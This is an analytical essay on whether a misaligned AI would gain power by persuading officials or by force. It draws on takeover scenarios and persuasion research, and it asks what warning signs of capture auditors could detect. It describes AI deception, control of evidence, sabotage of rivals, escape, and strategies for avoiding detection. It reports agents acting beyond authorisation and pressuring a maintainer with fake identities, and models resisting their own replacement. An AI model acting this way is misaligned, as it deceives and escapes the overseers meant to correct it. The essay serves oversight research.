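Kokotajlo and colleagues don't claim that a superhuman AI could convince anyone of anything. They think the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Their short summary of the ending explains that the AI needs a rapid rollout and "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways". It is believable that a lobbyist's skill would be enough to persuade the committee, which has already voted to race, but harder to believe that it would be enough for everything that follows. An ordinary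 lobbyist competes with other lobbyists and can't decide which safety findings his audience will see. Agent-5 controls the evidence, so it needs much less eloquence than it otherwise would.

The speed at which officials come to trust Agent-5 is the least convincing part of the story. Most senior officials do so within a few months, whereas the energy minister took seven years to hand over her grid. Fear of China would make people hurry, and an earlier model, Agent-3, had built up a good record inside OpenBrain, but most of the officials had little experience of that model. They would have to either trust Agent-5 largely on the company's word or see it succeed at important things very quickly.

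### Political ascent instead of a coup

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a takeover that never reaches the violent stage. It uses the same fictional company, OpenBrain, but the AI is loyal to the chief executive, so a human ends up in charge. The case is still useful for comparing methods because, as its author points out, an AI that was exploiting the chief executive and planned to turn on him later would look basically the same from outside.

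The chief executive has the company's AI secretly trained to serve him. When members of the government's oversight committee think of taking more power for themselves, the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It lobbies for the government to combine all American AI projects, which removes the competitors most likely to expose it. It writes speeches and posts for nearly every ambitious person in the country, but writes better ones for the chief executive and his allies and occasionally sabotages his rivals. It also tilts social media sites slightly in his favor. One of his associates wins the 2028 presidential election and appoints him as a special adviser. The chief executive then replaces the other advisers with his own people until the president holds only formal authority and he makes the decisions, as Japanese shoguns did under their emperors.

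In an earlier version, he took power in a military coup. The author changed this after concluding that a superintelligence able to control robots well enough to defeat the army could probably use a less heavy-handed method. Even with such a system, a coup might cause a lot of needless turmoil and resistance.

The conclusion follows if the system is far better than people at everything, as the scenario assumes, but not if its abilities are uneven. Political skill is harder to practise than drone warfare, so a system might become superb at fighting while it was still mediocre at politics, and persuasion would then be harder than force. The chief executive's AI has also put back doors in the Pentagon's autonomous weapons. He never uses them, but having them as a fallback makes political failure much less dangerous for him.

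### From nudging groups to steering particular people

One commenter on the scenario doubted that such subtle influence would make much difference and guessed, with low confidence, that it could multiply the odds of the chief executive becoming dictator by no more than about ten. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, a tenfold increase raises them to 1 to 100, or roughly a 1% chance. The commenter compared the AI to TikTok, which chooses what millions of people watch but was probably never able to put a much more pro-Beijing candidate in power. Large shifts would be hard to hide from the people who were losing.

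The author replied that the AI could tailor its messages to each individual, and that the chief executive already has power and prestige. The result depends heavily on the starting odds, since the same factor of ten would turn odds of 1 to 10 into even odds. Another participant argued that the AI would need only the political skill of the best humans, because it would be a collective of millions and not a single agent. The sceptic eventually accepted that the plan would probably work if the AI were as wildly superhuman at politics as *AI 2027* assumes, but still doubted that it would work for a weaker AI.

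Another commenter made the more basic criticism that the scenario has no mechanism for an AI to go from nudging large categories of people to persuading individual actors to do distinct things. There is a good deal of research on the first ability, but the commenter had seen no evidence for the second, except perhaps that an AI might learn someone's secrets and blackmail them, which would be coercion rather than persuasion.

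This criticism fits the evidence on persuasion, which consists almost entirely of averages. Nobody could have used the experiment with Brazilian mayors, for example, to make a particular mayor send out tax reminders.

Suppose a plan needs five specific officials to each take a certain action, and each has a 20% chance of doing so anyway. All five will act about 0.03% of the time. If an AI raises each chance to 30%, the plan succeeds about 0.24% of the time, which is nearly eight times as often, but it will still almost certainly fail. If the plan instead needs any five out of fifty such officials, an average of ten will go along without any persuasion.

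An AI that could only nudge people would do best with plans that didn't depend on any particular person. It could wait to see which senators favoured automation and then help them. This limit would matter less in a large legislature, where many combinations of votes can pass a law. It would still be a serious problem wherever one stubborn person could block the plan, such as a president who must sign the law or an engineer who can cut the power.

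An adviser who talks to a person in power for hours a day might change their views more than slightly. Nobody has tested this on such people, but both scenarios assume it.

### When rivals are close behind

Persuasion takes time, and a misaligned system may not have much. Developers replace their models often, and competitors may be only months behind. A system that needed five years to win a government's trust could be replaced by a better one in the second year. This is the main argument for expecting a system to use force, or at least a faster method than patient advice.

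A simple comparison shows how much patience makes sense. Suppose a system would have a 10% chance of taking over by force today. If it uses persuasion, it needs three years and then succeeds 60% of the time, but each year there is a probability *r* that a newer system replaces or overtakes it. Persuasion then works with probability

(1 − *r*)³ × 0.6.

This is better than 10% as long as *r* is below about 45%. If persuasion takes seven years, as it did with the minister, *r* has to be below about 23%. The numbers are invented, and the comparison assumes that the system gets nothing if it fails by either method.

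*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) describes a scenario in which OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, runs out of time. The AI Futures Project wrote both this scenario and *AI 2027*, but in this one OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. One of them develops Elara-3, an AI that really is on its developers' side. The government orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to examine each other. Agent-4 confuses the results, but the president has it shut down anyway.

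By then, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and that copy has escaped onto computers around the world. The copy publishes itself online and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It admits that they have reason not to trust it fully, but argues that they should trust the United States even less, because America is about to dominate them. It promises that they can switch it off whenever they like, and warns that countries that turn it down will fall behind. It also mentions to leaders who might be interested that it could help them personally.

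The United States threatens sanctions and offers to share 15% of its AI computing power with countries that cooperate. Even so, more than a dozen governments, including those of India, Brazil and Russia, cautiously start using Agent-4 for low-stakes tasks. As international tension rises, many of them let it control drone and missile targeting, and it hacks into the military software of the others.

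Agent-4 has gained weapons through persuasion, but not enough. It and its Chinese ally estimate a 10% chance of taking over. They could gather more resources by waiting, but the United States has more computers, so Elara-3 would soon be far ahead of them. They try to push the countries into a major war, and when that looks unlikely to work, they make a deal. The Chinese system will get half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies.

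For Agent-4 this is a sensible bargain. To a system that doesn't mind risk, a 10% chance of everything is worth at most a tenth of everything. A promised quarter is worth more than that if the promise has a better than 40% chance of being kept. A system that is unlikely to win may therefore settle for less than a takeover, and this is more likely when the humans have a rival system on their side. In the story, humans keep Earth but lose three-quarters of everything else.

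A misaligned system would be under less time pressure if it could pass its goals on to its successor, as Agent-4 does when it designs Agent-5. But to do that, it would have to solve the alignment problem that its developers failed to solve, and skill at politics might not make it any better than they were at controlling what a smarter AI wants.

A misaligned system could instead persuade governments to hold its rivals back. The chief executive's AI does this when it lobbies for a single national project. In the story about competing AIs, the final treaty bans AI research and development for about a year, partly because the misaligned systems want the ban. A misaligned system might therefore campaign for the same pause as people who worry about misaligned systems. This is awkward, but it isn't a decisive argument against a pause, since people could use the time to examine existing systems.

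### Which route would suit the system better

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* describes the conditions in which persuasion would be a better choice than force. Its imaginary AI can run properly only in one large data centre, so it can't escape without becoming much less intelligent. Because it needs to survive to achieve its goals, it regards even a small chance of shutdown as unacceptable. If it prepared to use force, its preparations would at some stage be big enough to notice but too small to defend. People would investigate a half-built drone factory, and a secret biology laboratory even sooner.

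This AI courts the public because winning over the staff who look after it might not be enough either. The staff might turn on one another unless it persuaded all the important ones at nearly the same time, and legislators, the public or a foreign state could still force a shutdown. In the same message, it offers enthusiasts something close to a religion, promises economic renewal to more practical people, and hints to the most sophisticated readers, almost as a threat, that it is going to win and they might as well help.

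The post's author argues that persuasion would be less risky for an AI than seizing infrastructure, because people watch for open threats more than for changes in opinion. The author also finds it hard to imagine a situation in which an AI has no safe way to shift beliefs even slightly. That seems right for any single message, but a mass movement devoted to an AI would be much easier to notice, and some of its opponents would surely call for the AI's shutdown. The author accepts that the argument depends on slow progress and on one system being well ahead of the others, and describes the whole idea as very uncertain.

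| | Persuasion alone | Force alone | Persuasion, then force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities needed | Political judgement, useful advice, long concealment | Hacking, weapons design, military planning | Some of both, though officials may supply the weapons |
| People who must cooperate | Enough officials to pass each measure, and nobody able to reverse it later | Few or none, perhaps some allies to rent servers | Officials, until machines can replace them |
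| Speed | Probably years | Possibly hours once ready, after long preparation | About two and a half years from the committee's vote to the killing in *AI 2027* |
| Consequences of discovery | Often a dismissal or a correction, since slanted advice can pass for a mistake | Shutdown or war | Mild at first, severe once weapons are involved |
| Exposure to rival AI systems | High, because rivals have time to warn leaders or replace the system | Lower if the attack is quick, but rivals may help the defence | High until the system has absorbed its rivals or made a deal with them |
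| Reversibility | People can undo it while they still have the will and the means | Very low after a successful attack | Good early on, then almost none |
| Robots or weapons | Not needed to gain authority, but people or robots must keep the power on | Weapons needed to win, and robots to do without people | Needed by the end |

Much of persuasion's appeal comes from the difference shown in the discovery row. A minister who catches her AI adviser exaggerating will probably tell it to be more careful, but soldiers who find it making a virus will respond far more severely. A failed attempt at persuasion may also leave the system in its job and able to try again, while a failed attack probably ends its chances.

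Force has a further disadvantage while a rogue AI still depends on people for maintenance. A system that killed its engineers in 2027 might have nobody to repair its cooling in 2028. Consensus-1 waits until robots can do everything, and gets people to pay for the robots in the meantime.

Force looks better to a system that expects to lose its position soon, perhaps because developers have scheduled its replacement or investigators are close to proving that it is misaligned. It has less to lose by gambling, just as an army that expects to be weaker next year has a reason to attack now. Force also suits a system that already controls weapons but faces people who won't change their minds. In discussing warning signs, Karnofsky similarly notes that revolutions can start suddenly, because people who have been waiting see a chance to act together.

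Combining persuasion with force suits a system that can influence officials today and expects to control machines later. This is probably the most natural plan for a capable and patient system, since it can use lawful permissions to get the factories that force would need. But it carries the risks of both approaches, because officials may refuse at the start and a military build-up leaves physical evidence that rivals and inspectors could find. Persuasion alone makes more sense if the system's goals don't require getting rid of people, or if it can get everything it wants from humans who believe they are still in charge.

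### Two incidents in 2026

AI systems have already used both deception and hacking outside the limits people set for them. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave hacking challenges to AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions.

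In the most serious case, the model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. The project's maintainer had to approve the change, so the model invented several online identities and used them to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and rejected the change.

This was manipulation aimed at a person whose decision counted, but on a very small scale and only as a step in a technical attack. The institute's technical paper, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, describes the model as trying to solve its assigned challenge, possibly without fully recognising that it was dealing with real people.

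Earlier that month, during another hacking test, OpenAI's agents used technical means to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

In both incidents, the agents were pursuing better results on narrow tasks, not attempting a takeover, so neither incident shows how a system would prefer to take over. Because the tests were about hacking, it is also no surprise that most of what happened was hacking. No one gave the agents a choice between advising a minister for six years and attacking a power station. The maintainer's case suggests only that a model may turn to people when code alone isn't enough, and one case can't show how often that happens.

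### If leaders sincerely approve

Someone might think a takeover is less bad if the leaders who allow it sincerely approve. Nobody has to die for the system to gain power. Hospitals and courts keep working, and people with the legal right to make the decision have made it. If they knew the system's real goals and still wanted it in charge, their approval would deserve some respect. They might also have bargained for something in return, as the Americans do in the story about competing AIs.

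On the opposite view, leaders' approval counts for little if it is based on a lie, as when someone signs away a house after a fraudster has misdescribed the contract. Voters also give a minister authority for only a few years, and it is doubtful that she can use it to commit their grandchildren to a ruler they can never remove. If the AI system has changed what she wants as well as what she believes, her approval may show only how effectively the system influenced her.

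The outcome of a takeover depends more on the AI system's goals than on how it gained power. Karnofsky thinks a compromise would be good if AIs deserve rights, but he doesn't expect one from AIs that have defeated humanity. Their goals might not include beauty or preventing suffering. He was writing about defeat by force, but the same goals would be just as bad if the AIs gained power by persuading a parliament to vote for it.

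A peaceful takeover is better than a violent one with the same outcome. But people who approve of a takeover are less likely to resist while they could still succeed, and one that starts peacefully may turn violent later. In *AI 2027*, the AI Consensus-1 has official permission for its last expansion, then kills almost everyone a few months later.

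## What warning signs the account predicts

Leaders who sincerely approve of an AI system's growing role have no reason to raise the alarm, so outsiders such as journalists, auditors and opposition politicians would have to look for warning signs. They would need to examine who advises the leader, what the advice gets wrong and which decisions would be hard to undo. A takeover by persuasion should leave some evidence of this kind at each stage, but a loyal adviser would often leave the same evidence.

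### Signs at each stage

An AI adviser can't safely mislead the energy minister while several other people are telling her the truth, so the early warning signs are changes in where her information comes from. At first, she gets forecasts from the grid company, a university and her own engineers. A few years later, all three get their forecasts from the AI. She still receives three forecasts, but they agree only because they come from the same system. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a similar example, in which the reports against a politician's adviser all come from the same system. An outsider could discover this by asking each source where its information came from.

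The middle signs appear once the AI adviser starts to use its position. People who could contradict it leave or lose their access to the minister. For example, she might stop inviting her chief engineer to meetings after the AI finds several mistakes in his work, or an old political ally might resign over a leak that the AI traced to his office. The AI's advice also starts to err in one direction, whereas an honest forecaster should overestimate the cost of keeping human operators about as often as it underestimates it.

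The late signs are hard-to-reverse decisions that give the system more powers, resources or protection from replacement. The law against suspending the system is an obvious example. A fifteen-year contract with a ruinous cancellation fee would have a similar effect, as would selling the old control equipment for scrap. Outsiders can see these decisions more easily than the earlier signs, because somebody has to pass the law or sign the contract, but may have little time left to act.

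Savings alone don't explain why such a decision has to be permanent, since the grid would probably save nearly as much if parliament granted the same powers for two years at a time. It would be suspicious if the adviser never mentioned that option, or raised a new objection whenever somebody else did. A loyal adviser might also favour a long commitment, perhaps to reassure investors in a power station, but reassuring investors is a poor reason for a permanent rule about who may switch the adviser off.

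### Why most of the signs are weak

A loyal adviser that was right for six years would earn the minister's trust too. Her staff would consult it because its advice was good, and the chief engineer might really have made the mistakes. Unplanned drift would also produce the early signs, and eventually many of the late ones.

An example with invented numbers shows how little the common signs prove. Say that misaligned AI advisers have captured 5% of government offices, meaning that they effectively control what those offices decide. Out of 1,000 offices, there are then 50 captured ones and 950 ordinary ones. An inspector visits an office and finds that everyone there consults the same AI system. If this happens in 90% of captured offices and 60% of ordinary ones, it happens in 45 captured offices and 570 ordinary ones. The chance that the inspector is in a captured office has risen only from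 5% to

45 ÷ (45 + 570) ≈ 7%.

In another office, the inspector finds something much rarer, which happens in 40% of captured offices and 2% of ordinary ones. That makes 20 captured offices and 19 ordinary ones, so the chance is

20 ÷ (20 + 19) ≈ 51%.

The rare sign is much better evidence of capture than the use of a single system, even though most captured offices don't show it. It is 20 times as common in captured offices as in ordinary ones, while the use of a single system is only 1.5 times as common.

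The common sign is more useful when it is missing. Only 5 captured offices lack it, compared with 380 ordinary ones, so an office whose staff use several unrelated sources has about a 1% chance of being captured. If the inspector doesn't find the rare sign, the chance falls only to about 3%, because 30 captured offices lack that sign.

Early signs also tend to appear together because they often share a cause, the wish to save time and money. If three signs like the first one always appear together, an inspector who treats them as independent will put the chance at about 15% instead of 7%. The politician made the same mistake when he counted one AI as several sources.

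These percentages are invented because there is not yet a confirmed case of a captured office from which to estimate real ones. Two people who see the same signs in the same ministry can therefore assume different percentages and reach very different conclusions, even if both calculate correctly.

### Signs that would discriminate better

The best evidence of misalignment would be something that a misaligned system has a reason to produce and that wouldn't result from loyal advice or ordinary convenience. Errors in what the system says about its own powers are a good candidate, especially if its other advice is accurate.

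Suppose auditors find ten mistakes in what the minister's adviser has told her about its own role, such as how much it would save by running the grid at night or how dangerous it would be to suspend it. If honest mistakes are independent and equally likely to favour a bigger or smaller role for the adviser, the chance that all ten favour a bigger one is 1 in 1,024. The auditors should also check what it said about a competitor's system that could do the same job, because an adviser that simply overrated automation would overrate that system too.

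A very good adviser makes few mistakes. If one recommendation in 500 contains an error, and one in twenty concerns the adviser's own role, auditors would have to check about 100,000 recommendations to find ten errors concerning that role.

The same slant in advice to offices that have no contact with one another would also need explaining. The ministries of energy, defence and finance have different problems, so it would be odd if all three were advised to hand more work to the same system. However, systems can have the same slant without coordinating. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus tested 11 models for *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) and found that all of them overrated AI in some respects. They first asked the models for five recommendations on questions about investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first when it did, but the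 researchers don't call this result a bias because nobody knows how often AI should appear.

They then gave the models details of real American jobs and asked them to estimate the pay. Changing only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI-related one, raised the estimates by about 10%. In reality, the AI jobs paid less than 3% more than closely matched jobs. Trabelsi and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, which may just be enthusiastic writing about AI in the models' training data. Models like these could nudge every ministry towards automation at once, much as the drift account predicts. It would be more suspicious if the slant favoured one system over its rivals and disappeared from any office that switched to an unrelated system.

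Advice that changes when the system's own interests change is probably the most useful sign, because people can compare the system with itself. For *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues wrote 1,000 cases in which someone had to decide whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly higher on standard tests. They had each model judge every case twice, telling it once that it was the system in use and once that it was the proposed replacement.

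Thirteen of the 23 models reversed their advice in more than 40% of cases, recommending keeping the old system when they were the old system and replacing it when they were the new one. One version of Grok 4 Fast did so in 78% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.5%. Random answers don't explain this, because they would have produced the opposite reversal just as often, and that was extremely rare. Models often mentioned the cost and risk of switching when they were the old system, then dismissed the same concerns when they were the replacement.

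Migliarini and colleagues also asked the models to judge the cases as outsiders. These judgments were closer to the answers the models gave as the replacement than to those they gave as the old system, so the inconsistency came mainly from the models resisting replacement. The inconsistency was greatest when the new system was only slightly better. A minister would therefore be most likely to receive slanted advice when the decision was close enough that either answer seemed reasonable.

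The experiment doesn't show that the models wanted to survive. Migliarini and colleagues say they measured choices, not motives, and a model told that it is the system in use may argue for that side as a lawyer argues for a client. Consistency doesn't prove good judgement either. In a version with real test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival at least half the time, including some with lower scores.

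Suppose an AI adviser tells the energy minister in March that a neighbouring country changed its grid software without trouble. In May, the adviser's developer announces a successor to it, and in June the adviser warns her that any change of software could cause blackouts. It may have learned something new between March and June. But that would be hard to believe if the developer postponed the successor and the adviser then went back to its earlier opinion.

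A system that expected its successor to share its goals would have less reason to resist being replaced, so it might not show this warning sign. When Migliarini and colleagues told one model that the new system was a fine-tuned version of the old one, its reversals fell from 77% to 68%.

The signs also differ in which of the four views they would support.

| What people would see | View it would support | What else might explain it |
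|---|---|---|
| A leader who has always refused to give AI systems more power agrees after a few conversations, with no new facts and no record of good advice | A superhuman persuader could win over any leader | A political bargain or private pressure |
| Officials check an accurate adviser less each year, and its few errors favour its own powers | A trusted adviser needs no unusual eloquence | A general bias towards automation |
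| Copies of one system in separate offices all favour that system over its rivals | The trusted-adviser view, with copies that share a goal | Shared training, or a developer promoting its product |
| Advice about replacing the system changes whenever its own prospects change | The trusted-adviser view, and it would count against drift | New information about the cost of switching |
| Offices with unrelated systems all give AI more authority, even after they change systems | Authority drifts to AI without a plot | Systems that secretly cooperate |
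| Officials overrule the adviser, rivals expose its slanted advice, and later governments take powers back | Leaders and institutions resist | A system that gives way on matters it cares little about |

### If the system waits for one decisive request

In the worst case, the system's scheming would produce none of the early or middle signs. Like the hidden enemy in Sobel's model, the system would behave exactly like a loyal adviser until the decisive request. It would recommend a competitor's product when that was better, and cooperate with its replacement if it expected the successor to continue the scheme.

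Such a record can reassure the minister only up to a point. Suppose she starts with a 5% fear that her adviser is misaligned, and that half of all misaligned advisers are perfectly patient while the rest eventually give themselves away. If she watches for long enough to rule out the impatient ones, her estimate falls to

2.5 ÷ (2.5 + 95) ≈ 2.6%.

Another twenty years of good advice would leave it there.

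Sceptics can fairly object that examining records can't test a claim compatible with every possible record. The same reasoning would cast suspicion on every honest civil servant. An adviser's good behaviour isn't evidence of a plot, since a loyal adviser behaves well too. The objection leaves open whether patient systems can exist, but belief in them has to rest on something other than the adviser's conduct, such as evidence about how training shapes a system's goals.

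The wider account also makes predictions that people can check before an AI makes a decisive request. It requires systems that can keep an aim hidden through updates, and officials who stop verifying what they read. A perfectly patient system would probably have less capable predecessors, and if those had similar goals, some of them should have tried something clumsy. If many generations of AI advisers passed without a clumsy attempt, the patient adviser would become less plausible, unless the aims and the skill to hide them first appeared in the same generation.

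The account predicts that the decisive request will be for something that increases the system's control and that people can't take back. But by the time anyone sees such a request, it may be too late for confirming the account to help.

The same problem arises in a dispute about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which rates the risk from misaligned models as low, partly because Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. If the models can't hide misconduct well, Anthropic's failure to find serious misconduct is good evidence that there isn't any. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) accepts that present models probably lack strong covert abilities but expects this to become less true. He also doubts that misalignment is less dangerous when it depends on context, because the context might be "you have the leverage to gain a lot from doing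 this", as it could be for the patient adviser.

His other objection is that the people watching for warning signs may miss them. Claude models had broken into three real websites during tests, and Anthropic didn't notice until it carried out a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. The intrusions show that a company can miss misconduct that nobody has tried hard to conceal, though they are little evidence of whether a model can hide a long plan.

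Some models may also behave better when told they are being tested. When Migliarini and colleagues told a reasoning version of Qwen3-30B that it was in an evaluation, its reversals fell from 33% to 20%. However, its results varied so much between runs that the drop could be due to chance.

### What people had looked for by late 2026

The earliest sign is that officials consult the same few AI systems. This is easy to find in surveys of public-sector workers, but it is among the weakest signs. Two public broadcasters in Washington State, Cascade PBS and KNKX, looked more closely at what officials were asking. They requested two years of ChatGPT records from nearly a dozen cities and examined thousands of pages of conversations. They found that ChatGPT use was widespread in Bellingham and Everett, where officials asked for help with policy documents, letters from the mayors and replies to residents.

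Most of the city officials' conversations with ChatGPT were mundane, according to OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025). Staff debugged code, formatted spreadsheets and made their emails sound friendlier. Some also used it for work more closely tied to decisions, such as researching software for the city to buy and writing the criteria for judging contracts.

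A software contract in Bellingham looked suspicious for reasons other than the use of AI. KNKX (2026) reports that a city employee asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor" the software company VertexOne and exclude a competitor "without explicitly saying so". Some of ChatGPT's wording appeared unchanged in the city's requirements. VertexOne won the five-year, $2.7 million contract with a bid $1 million higher than the competitor's, which came second in the city's scoring. The city started an investigation after reporters asked for comment.

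The conversation shows that a person asked for the slant. Someone who saw only the finished requirements and knew that an AI had helped write them might have blamed the AI. An AI's aims therefore can't be reliably inferred from one-sided documents alone, and the original conversations can help show where a slant came from.

Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* says that how government employees use AI was "a question almost no one else was asking", and that similar investigations followed elsewhere. The Washington reporting mainly covers what employees did with ChatGPT. It can't show whether ChatGPT's advice favoured its own interests, because that would require comparing many answers with what later proved true. Outsiders would find this comparison even harder to make in companies, where they usually have no right to see the conversations.

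Sharma and colleagues studied members of the public and looked for users who put Claude's judgement above their own, which is close to an early sign. Strong cases were rare. Among conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs or actions, evidence that the distortion had happened was more common when the user treated the AI as an authority. The deference and the distortion could have had a common cause, such as a personal crisis.

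In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic considered whether the model might shape the information that reached important decision-makers in government to increase its own powers. Anthropic thought major governments accounted for most of the remaining risk outside AI developers. It judged the model very unlikely to have stable goals that would lead it to do this, and added that governments are cautious about new technology. It expected people to have a fairly good chance of noticing an attempt, either in the model's written reasoning or through "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations".

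Anthropic based this judgement mostly on general tests of the model. It described its tests for government settings as "very lightweight" and said it had limited visibility into how governments used its models. One would also expect clumsy recommendations from an incompetent schemer, not from a schemer as capable as the energy minister's adviser.

The same report mentions that, in Anthropic's tests, its models tended to view Anthropic and its leaders slightly more positively than they viewed competing developers. Anthropic presented this as an anecdotal observation and did not think it amounted to a tendency to sabotage competitors.

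These investigations offer no example of an AI system getting a human adviser removed from a government or company, or gaining a power there that protected it from replacement. Most of this work wasn't designed to find such cases, so the lack of examples doesn't show that there are none. In the invented example, even if inspectors searched every office for the rare sign, there would still be about a 3% chance that an office where they found nothing was captured.
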